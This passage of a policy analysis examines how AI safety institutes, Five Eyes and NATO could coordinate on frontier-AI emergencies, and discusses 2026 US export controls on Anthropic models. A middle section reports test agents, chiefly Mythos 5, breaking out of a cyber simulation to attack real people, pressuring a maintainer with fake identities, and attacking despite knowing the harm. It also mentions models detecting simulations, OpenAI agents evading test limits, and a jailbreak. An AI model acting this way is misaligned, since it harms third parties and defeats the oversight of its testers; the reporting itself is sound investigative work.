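Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since extended the work on leaks with a joint evaluation of how agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. The Australian breach was a related problem, so two of the institutes with directly relevant experience are in countries outside both Five Eyes and NATO.

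### What a planned exercise leaves out

Pooling experts helped. Without the other members' code and logs, Singapore might not have found its error, and without Japanese speakers the institutes would have mislabelled nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers. The members also gained shared tools and annotation guides. Perhaps most usefully, their staff got to know each other; the pilot teams met every week.

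But the organisers chose the models, the tasks and the reviewers in advance. Nobody had to persuade a company to hand over an unreleased model overnight, find out which model had caused the harm, or decide whether a foreign colleague could see an intercepted message. The language test took months from the first prompts to the full report, which is reasonable for research but gives little idea of how fast the same people could work if a hospital's computer systems were down.

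The United States was also absent from the later exercises, in which nine institutes took part, although the cyber testers used code that CAISI had written. The larger exercises therefore never tested cooperation with the government most likely to have early access to the model in an emergency.

The network's mission statement did not include a crisis role, and the network has published no sign of one since. The San Diego announcement and the account of the 2026 Seoul meeting do not mention one. The public record does not show whether the network has a duty officer, an alert procedure or a classified line. It may still have them, and the heads of the institutes presumably have each other's phone numbers. But a duty officer is only useful if people know whom to ring, and the members have little reason to hide one when they already publish routine technical advice, such as on debugging. It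 is safer to assume that there is none. Governments have planned for alerts in a separate document, the Paris declaration.

The members could fix some of this with a contact list that has someone on call in each time zone, which would cost almost nothing, and standard confidentiality terms for company data, which would cost little more. A classified line would be far harder to set up, as any exchange of secrets is, and the network might do better to leave that to others.

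### The UK institute investigates itself

In July 2026 the UK institute had to analyse a real incident that its own testing had caused. It was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. The staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as was common in such tests. Some of the agents then went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

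According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the behaviour began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The testers began checking the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs through software scans and expert readings of the transcripts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

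In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It conceded that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

UK AISI published its report on 4 August, seven days after the alert. The public had waited more than three months to hear about the Australian breach. The British case was easier partly because the institute had run the agents itself, so it already held the logs. It also had access to the models and employed people who could read the transcripts, and no foreign government could object to publication.

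Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. In its public account, the institute says that it is continuing to work with Anthropic and OpenAI and that a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is planned. It does not say there whether it warned the rest of the network before 4 August.

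An early warning could have been useful because, if giving agents internet access was common practice, another institute might have been running the same model in the same way that week. Seven days is quick for a public report but slow for a message telling colleagues to disconnect a system. The institute may have sent such a message privately. If so, that would be worth disclosing, because it would be the best evidence so far that the network can deal with an emergency.

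The deeper analysis took until 23 October, 87 days after the alert. The institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group would see versions with sensitive information removed. This arrangement resembles the intelligence world's need-to-know rule, but the two organisations could agree on it without needing foreign disclosure officials. Each published its own analysis, and the institute also shared the transcripts with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, which is consistent with the institute's count once the single GPT-5.6 Sol run is added.

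The central question was whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken real people for part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited the model's summary of its own earlier work and let it continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of them, the model usually acknowledged, if asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

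On the first night of an emergency, investigators have to rerun the task and watch what the suspect model does, because its own account of what it would do may be unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

That is becoming more difficult, because models increasingly recognise a simulation. This was a curiosity in the 2025 agent test, where annotators noticed at least seven cases in English. By October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the investigation because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

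The incident is good evidence that a civilian institute can contain a problem fast, analyse it well and publish. It is weaker evidence that the network can do the same, because one government and two companies did most of the work. Britain also had no settled procedure for the next case. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the minister, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the platform Hugging Face, also in July. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government's October plans included new incident response, but those plans were national.

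### What a smaller group would lose

Only three of the nine participants in the agent test belong to Five Eyes (Australia, Canada and the UK), and only three belong to NATO (Canada, France and the UK). Using either alliance would bring back the United States, which matters a great deal for access to models, but would exclude most of the institutes that have practised working together.

Losing Singapore would reduce testing skill the most. It helped run the pilot, led the language test and half of the agent test, and supplied Moonshot, the software members used for much of the work. Its staff also wrote the annotation guides. Other institutes could learn to do this, but not during an emergency.

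Japan contributed one of the datasets in the language test and ran the Japanese prompts independently to check Singapore's results. The judge model was least reliable in Japanese, so output in that language especially needs human evaluation. South Korea tested how a model's size and the randomness of its output affected an agent's safety, and helped to analyse the cyber results.

Alliance members have speakers of many languages, so the loss of languages is easy to exaggerate. Canada did the Cantonese work, and Australia ran its own tests in Mandarin. Intelligence agencies employ linguists too, but translating an intercepted message is a different skill from judging whether a model's polite reply in Korean is really a refusal. Developers also take the problem seriously. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model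 Forum, the leading developers' industry body, cites the network's test as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

Losing the European Union would mean losing legal powers as well as technical help. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the office was one of three bodies that ran the cyber agents. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies that refuse. The UK institute has no such power, and it lost pre-release access in June 2026 because of American export controls. The Commission could not freely share what it obtained, since the Act protects trade secrets and allows confidential exchanges with foreign regulators only under suitable agreements. But it could require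 a company to answer questions. No member institution of either alliance can do this for the whole European market, and France and the other EU states in NATO would not bring that power with them.

Kenya is the only African member. Its institute wrote ten fraud tasks of its own for the agent test, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. In the Kiswahili part of the language test, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so advice based on one model could be badly wrong for people using the other. If criminals first tried an AI-assisted fraud in East Africa, a Five Eyes team might not see it until it reached a bank in London.

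France, which is in NATO but not Five Eyes, contributed a test environment and ran its own version of the agent test on a model it hosted. Australia, which is in Five Eyes but not NATO, ran part of the cyber test. New Zealand, the only Five Eyes member outside the institutes' network, has taken no part in the joint exercises.

A smaller group may move faster and leak less. Three institutes finished the pilot in about two months, including the time to find and fix a bug, while nine needed longer for the language test. The comparison is loose because the nine had far more to do, including translating thousands of prompts. The joint tests provide no evidence about leaks, since they contained little that anyone would want to steal. But each extra recipient is another person who might talk and another computer that someone might break into. The UK institute and Anthropic acted on the same reasoning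 when they let only a few researchers read the full transcripts.

But a small group need not come from a single alliance. The three institutes in the pilot were American, British and Singaporean, and Singapore belongs to neither Five Eyes nor NATO. If the main evidence were a company's log files, governments could choose three or four institutes for their skills and send the others a short summary the same day. They would have to agree the confidentiality terms beforehand, whereas Five Eyes has the real advantage of a small group that already exists. When the evidence includes an intercepted message, that advantage probably outweighs the loss of other institutes' skills for the first few hours. The case for leaving Singapore out seems much weaker when the evidence is a transcript that the developer is willing to share.

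## The Five Eyes statements on AI in 2026

Five Eyes, a small existing group, made two public statements about frontier models in 2026. The heads of its cyber security agencies issued a joint statement on 22 June, and its home affairs ministers published a communiqué after meeting in Sydney in August. Both texts show that the five governments can agree on wording, but it is much harder to tell whether their experts had first examined the same evidence.

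### The June statement

The six signatories lead the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of Britain and New Zealand, the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* called these bodies signals intelligence agencies, and CNN's Regan, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, called them spy agencies. Neither label fits CISA, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and helps to protect civilian networks. The labels also obscure the advisory work of the others. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, for example, describes the Canadian centre as the single source of official cyber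 security advice for companies and the public. Someone who read only the news reports could easily have taken the statement for an intelligence assessment, when it came from officials who advise companies on routine security measures such as installing updates.

The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the text that the NSA published, but they did not say what would happen within months. Later in the text they made the milder claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

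Some journalists added a specific event to the agencies' forecast. Regan wrote that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, reported that the agencies had warned that models capable of serious cyber harm would be publicly available within months. The official text contains neither claim. The journalists' versions could be proved wrong, but the agencies' own forecast is almost impossible to check because they did not say what the industry expected or how much change would count as a transformation. The surge in AI-assisted attacks that Burnham described in November fits the warning and is the sort of thing the agencies seem to have had in mind, but an outsider who followed the news about AI could have made the same prediction in June.

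The agencies asked boards and executives to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They also recommended using AI to find weaknesses and spot unusual behaviour. They admitted that none of the steps was new, and Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) described the three pages as light on detail. The advice is still sensible, partly because an organisation can follow it without knowing which model an attacker is using. Olivia Shen, a specialist in AI and national security at the University of Sydney, told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". Those businesses are also the least likely to employ the "cyber leaders" whom the agencies want executives to empower.

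The signatories did not ask anyone to report AI incidents, or ask developers to share their logs with victims. The head of the Australian centre signed the statement four days after the Services Australia breach, before her government knew about it. Tighter access controls might have kept the agent out, but nothing the five agencies requested would have alerted the Australian government any sooner.

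### Joint message or joint analysis

The agencies published no evidence for their forecast. They named no model, test result or attack, and gave no example to support their claim that adversaries already use AI to move faster. Unnamed officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models had added to the urgency (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). According to Axios, developers in both countries had narrowed the gap with the leading American developers sooner than intelligence agencies expected. One of its examples was Fugu Ultra, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It switches between publicly available models, and the company says it can match Anthropic's Mythos.

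The statement does not mention China or Japan. If the officials were right, some intelligence assessment probably lay behind it, though it may have been an American one that the other four accepted. The statement contains no evidence, as one would expect whether it was a sanitised version of a shared secret assessment or the result of six offices exchanging drafts until nobody objected. An outside reader cannot tell which happened, so the statement is a joint message but only weak evidence of joint analysis. The signatories wrote that the way they share information about cyber threats is critical to their collective security, and there is little reason to doubt that they share a lot. But passing on reports of attacks is different from running a model together and agreeing on what it can do.

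The technical work that the agencies have described in public was national:

- Australia's signals agency published information on frontier models on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. ASD (2026) followed this on 30 April with a fuller account of what such models can and cannot do.
- New Zealand’s National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) describes a programme in which the centre uses frontier models itself, works with the companies that provide them, and consults vendors who have been testing them.
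- Canada's centre gained access to Mythos in early June as part of Anthropic's staggered release, according to Nichols (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*. Later that month the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the model.

Each agency seems to have gone to the companies rather than to a copy held by the alliance. Separate tests have some value, since the institutes' pilot showed how easily one team can make a mistake that another catches. But the teams have to compare results to catch such mistakes, and the agencies have not described doing so. The Canadian case also shows that being in Five Eyes does not protect a partner's access to an American model.

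Publishing alone was also faster than publishing jointly. Australia published something about Mythos two days after Anthropic's announcement, while the joint statement came after 76 days. The comparison is rough because the five did not say what prompted their statement or when they started writing it. Once the joint text was out, the national agencies could adapt it quickly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued its own appeal to organisations across Canada two days later.

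The American agencies do not always include their Five Eyes partners when they publish findings about the misuse of frontier models. On 8 September, NSA (2026) announced an advisory accusing AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The NSA issued the advisory with the FBI and CISA, but without the other four countries. The partners may have had little to add, since the victims were American companies.

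### Earlier guidance and a wider circle

The Five Eyes cyber agencies have often issued unclassified advice with agencies from many other countries. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Agencies from sixteen other countries co-signed it, including France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Agencies from eight of the institute network's ten members had therefore signed common AI security advice a year before the network existed. The other two members, Kenya and the EU itself, had not signed, though several EU states had.

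Two months later the Australian centre led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for organisations that use AI systems. Agencies from Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden joined the five. The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with only Five Eyes partners. In December 2025, German and Dutch agencies joined guidance led by CISA and the Australian centre on using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs factories, power stations and waterworks.

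The lead agency can therefore choose its co-signatories to suit the subject. In the invented case of the water pump, once the NSA had approved a sanitised warning, the cyber agencies could ask their counterparts in Seoul, Singapore and Paris to issue it too, without any change to a treaty. A water company would then get the warning from a government office it already knew.

The long list of agency logos on these documents is weak evidence that the agencies could respond jointly to an emergency. The documents are manuals, which the agencies could spend months writing. An agency can endorse advice on access controls without seeing any secret evidence, and perhaps without testing anything. To issue a warning the same night, the agencies would need to agree beforehand who in each country can approve the text outside working hours.

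The Five Eyes countries could have shared a draft of the June statement with France or Japan, since nothing in it was too sensitive for them to read. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described its audience as senior decision-makers around the world, yet only the five signed it. They may have wanted to move quickly, or to get the attention that the Five Eyes name attracts. Axios and Regan both remarked on how rare such a warning was, and a statement signed by eighteen countries might have received less coverage.

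### The ministers in Sydney

The home affairs and security ministers met on 25 and 26 August, and their communiqué shows how far their concerns had moved in two years. The AI passage in the Five Country Ministerial (2024) is mostly about what people might make with AI: disinformation, malware, terrorist material, deepfake pornography and images of child sexual abuse. The ministers said then that they were sharing information on how each government was setting rules for AI and wanted their shared values to shape international standards. They did not mention exercises or access to models.

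At the Five Country Ministerial (2026), the ministers turned to the models themselves and discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny". They shared lessons from national tabletop exercises and committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They said the discussions were meant to support a coordinated response to national security risks from AI, which is closer to emergency planning than anything in the 2024 text.

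They did not publish the characteristics. An agreed list would be valuable because governments have no common trigger for treating an AI incident as an emergency. If the five had decided that any model able to break into a defended network without human help deserved scrutiny, an official who received a report of such a model would know that it justified a call abroad, and could expect the person who answered to agree. The communiqué records that they discussed the question, but it contains no promise to settle it.

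The wording on access is also vague, since "timely" could mean a month before release or a week after it. The ministers also described access as something to work out with industry. The United States did not promise to keep its partners connected, which seems a significant gap after Canada's experience in June.

Elsewhere in the communiqué, the ministers agreed to "joint assessment on emerging threats" from terrorism, including the radicalisation of young people online. They did not use that phrase about AI models. Read literally, the five countries agreed to assess terrorist threats together but only to exchange information about AI models. The difference may be accidental, since communiqués are worded less precisely than statutes.

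### What is public about the exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. The ministers referred to "respective national" exercises, which implies that each country had organised its own. They did not name the exercises or describe the lessons.

Other sources describe a few exercises, though it is uncertain whether the ministers had these in mind. CISA ran one in June 2024, in which more than fifty experts from government and industry practised responding to an AI security incident. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of scenarios in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, about thirty people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. The workshop was about the future implications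 of AI, so it may not have tested anyone's ability to act under pressure. For Australia, the article on crisis planning in The Strategist recommends adding AI incidents to the national exercise programme, including incidents whose effects spread from one sector to another.

Britain has helped to produce a more detailed public account, but the players came from outside Five Eyes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The UK AI Security Institute, RAND Europe and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed them. In each exercise, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second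 round, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that would not affect copies of the rival's model.

The officials spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They had no independent way to test the model and had to rely on its developer's account. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis. The players also disagreed about whether to keep threat intelligence within small groups of trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. This disagreement, which three rounds of play did not resolve, resembles the choice between Five Eyes and a broader network.

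Participants found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning. By that standard, the five agencies' June statement falls short, because it was a broad warning. But they issued it before an emergency, when nobody could say who would be most exposed. During an emergency, a water company would need to know which pump and which setting were affected.

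These were also exercises for people playing ministers, so they provide little evidence about whether technical staff in different countries could examine a suspect model together. Shamir and colleagues recommend that governments build independent technical capacity before a crisis. A government with that capacity could use it through any of the three channels.

### Live incidents

Neither the June statement nor the August communiqué describes the five governments testing a frontier model together or handling a live AI emergency. They may have done both in secret, as their agencies have exchanged intercepts since the 1940s and would not necessarily announce such work. The public texts are therefore good evidence that the five can agree on advice and compare plans, but they offer little indication of what their experts could do together overnight.

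By August, the ministers had real incidents to discuss. In July, several OpenAI agents had got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, according to the letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In early August, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported in the British press on the UK institute's own runaway agents. The communiqué mentions neither case. The ministers may have discussed both privately, but they could not have learned anything from the Australian breach, because their hosts first heard of it two weeks after the meeting ended.

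## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

When the Five Eyes ministers in Sydney promised to work on "timely access to frontier models", four of their five governments had already lost such access once. On 12 June the United States barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. It kept the controls in force for 18 days and made no exception for members of Five Eyes or NATO. The episode is a good test of whether belonging to an alliance gives a government access to the model its experts would have to analyse.

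### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to show the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may select those partners together with the government. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

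The text of the order does not mention allies. American agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but a friendly government has to ask for classified information to learn where the threshold lies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, which published the law that lets it demand access. The order favours Five Eyes over the institute network in one respect, because the NSA holds the threshold and already exchanges secrets with its partners, while CAISI's parent agency is only one of the bodies to consult. American findings about the most dangerous models may therefore start out in classified channels.

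Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It limited Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, to selected organisations. Another company then told the administration that it had found a way round the safeguards. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from both models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

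The two sides disagreed about a technical question. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

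A second team could have checked this by giving the same task to Fable 5 and a rival model. The UK AI Security Institute was well placed to do so because it had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the letter excluded it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that every model Anthropic tried in its own tests could reproduce the demonstration. The public therefore has a developer's account of its own product and an official's assurance that the government assessed it, but no independent result to compare with either.

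On 26 June Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June his department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, with extra filters against jailbreaks.

### Why the letter made no exception for allies

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

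- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Neither ground required Lutnick to treat Britain like China. Mayer Brown's lawyers call it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on them that covers every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The rule therefore applied to allies too, even to a British analyst with the highest clearance. Anthropic could apply for individual licences, so the Commerce Department could still restore an allied institute's access.

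The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the United States had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that view, every foreign account is another possible way for a thief to reach the models, and a stolen password can do as much damage whether it belongs to a British tester or a Chinese customer.

The procedure may have mattered as much as the reasoning. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the Commerce Department does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. State and Defense, which look after America's alliances, therefore had no guaranteed chance to ask how the letter would affect Britain or Canada.

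The letter's legality is also uncertain. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, but the same bureau had advised in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau the power to control such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. A court might eventually narrow the bureau's power, but an ally that needs a model immediately cannot wait for the judgment.

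The German broadcaster DW reported that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes a weekend of lobbying by the government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. It also repeats a remark to The Telegraph by a source close to Trump, who said there was "zero chance" of success. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). Britain got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else, which fits these accounts.

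A general exemption for Britons would have been hard to apply anyway, since Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. An exemption for a named institution was feasible, and Lutnick's second letter took that form. It let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the partners were American. So for four days, a British engineer employed by an approved American company could in principle use Mythos 5, while the British government's own testers could not.

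### The NSA's access and its partners'

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, two anonymous sources told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to a US official whose account The Economist's defence editor passed on. Anthropic uses Glasswing to give selected organisations early access to its Mythos models. Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the model, so the NSA's staff seem to have lost it only because Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone.

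The loss was partial. One source thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models three days after the letter. A team's access seems to have depended on which contract or programme provided it. This was an odd position for the NSA, because Trump had just asked its director to decide which models were dangerous.

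On 22 June, ten days into the controls, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their warning about frontier models. The cut-off does not discredit the warning, because they could draw on earlier tests and on models that were still available. But suppose a water company had reported that afternoon that an agent running on Mythos 5 had got into its pumps. The NSA could have sent GCHQ an intercepted message about the attackers within minutes. To find out what Mythos 5 would do next, however, someone would have had to run it, which depended on Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

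Chatham House argues that restricting foreign institutes and allies does not make the United States readier for a global crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence that governments would need. No publicly known emergency required Mythos 5 during the 18 days, so nobody can say how much harm the restriction would have done in one. But a victim in Canada or Britain would have had to rely on Anthropic's analysis or on whatever American officials chose to pass on.

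Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned of "over-reliance on certain models" and called for diversification, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Britain has no frontier model of its own, and hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning, TNW reported. Diversification would help these organizations, because a hospital can move its paperwork to another model. It would help investigators much less, because testing another model will not show why Mythos 5 caused harm.

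The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who suggest running frontier models locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Running a model locally would also let investigators use secret details in their tests without the developer seeing them. But the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable property, and the American government would have to let them leave the country. Neither seems likely for a model that the government has just judged too dangerous for foreigners to use over the internet.

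The problem does not arise with models that anyone can download, because a government with enough chips can run them without permission. TNW mentions that China's Kimi 2.7 remained freely available throughout the ban, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rivals such as Kimi. If an emergency involves a model of that kind, Five Eyes, NATO and the institute network all start with the same access to it, and the choice between them depends on people and secret evidence.

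### The "trusted partners" idea

The G7 summit opened in Évian, France, three days after Lutnick's letter. Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that representatives of several countries talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, at the first dinner about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". On 17 June the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led further talks with leaders and technology executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). RUSI's analysis describes the outcome as inconclusive.

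By the end of June, officials and companies were using "trusted partners" for at least three different groups. In the executive order, the phrase means organisations that developers and the government choose together for early access. In Lutnick's second letter, it refers to a list of American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, was limiting GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved. The phrase clearly extended to allied states only in the G7 talks, which produced no published list.

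A G7 list would also have divided countries differently, including Japan but excluding Australia and New Zealand. It might suit an emergency reasonably well, since five of the seven G7 states also belong to the institute network. But it would not have helped an Australian official investigating the breach at Services Australia.

Foreigners got access mostly through Glasswing. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic announced it was widening the programme, which Defense One puts at about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included health care, communications, power and water companies. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with the government to bring international partners back in. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

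Glasswing would help with only part of a joint analysis. Its members use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A water company in the programme could check whether the model can break into its pumps, which would be valuable on the first day of an attack. But the company might not have the logs of somebody else's agent, or permission to switch off the safeguards and test the model without them. RUSI's analysis separates access for defenders from access for governments and for independent evaluators, and notes that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. They should know this before an emergency begins.

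### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute had regained access to Mythos 5 by late July, when the model's agents attacked real people during the institute's cyber test. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Comparable American organisations got access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and that the week before it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

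Anthropic had not explained the decision, and there was no public sign that a government had ordered it. British officials saw a protectionist turn among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. A safety pause is a more mundane possible explanation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident and tightened its controls on others. But a pause does not explain why American testers received the model, unless their tests were of a different kind. Ticong also notes that Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

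The UK institute could still study Fable 5.1 after its public release. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has more safeguards, which would block some of the most important tests. By then it was also too late for the institute's findings to change the product. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute's staff were already investigating this behaviour in Mythos 5, so it would have been the obvious body to check the improvement before launch.

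The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a useful comparison because the EU belongs to neither alliance. ENISA agreed terms for Mythos 5 in early June but lost the model within days because of the controls. It began testing in September, but without Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

| Body | Alliances its country or union belongs to | During the controls | In September |
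|---|---|---|---|
| NSA (parts) | Five Eyes, NATO | Lost Mythos 5 | Not public |
| UK AI Security Institute | Five Eyes, NATO | No access to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 before release |
| ENISA | Neither | Lost its new access to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 |

Britain regained access to Mythos 5 several weeks before ENISA started its tests, which was of some value. The institute's record as a tester was probably a bigger reason for this than any treaty, because Anthropic had been giving the institute models and acting on its findings since at least 2025. If so, technical skill did more to secure access than alliance membership did until September, when skill was no longer enough.

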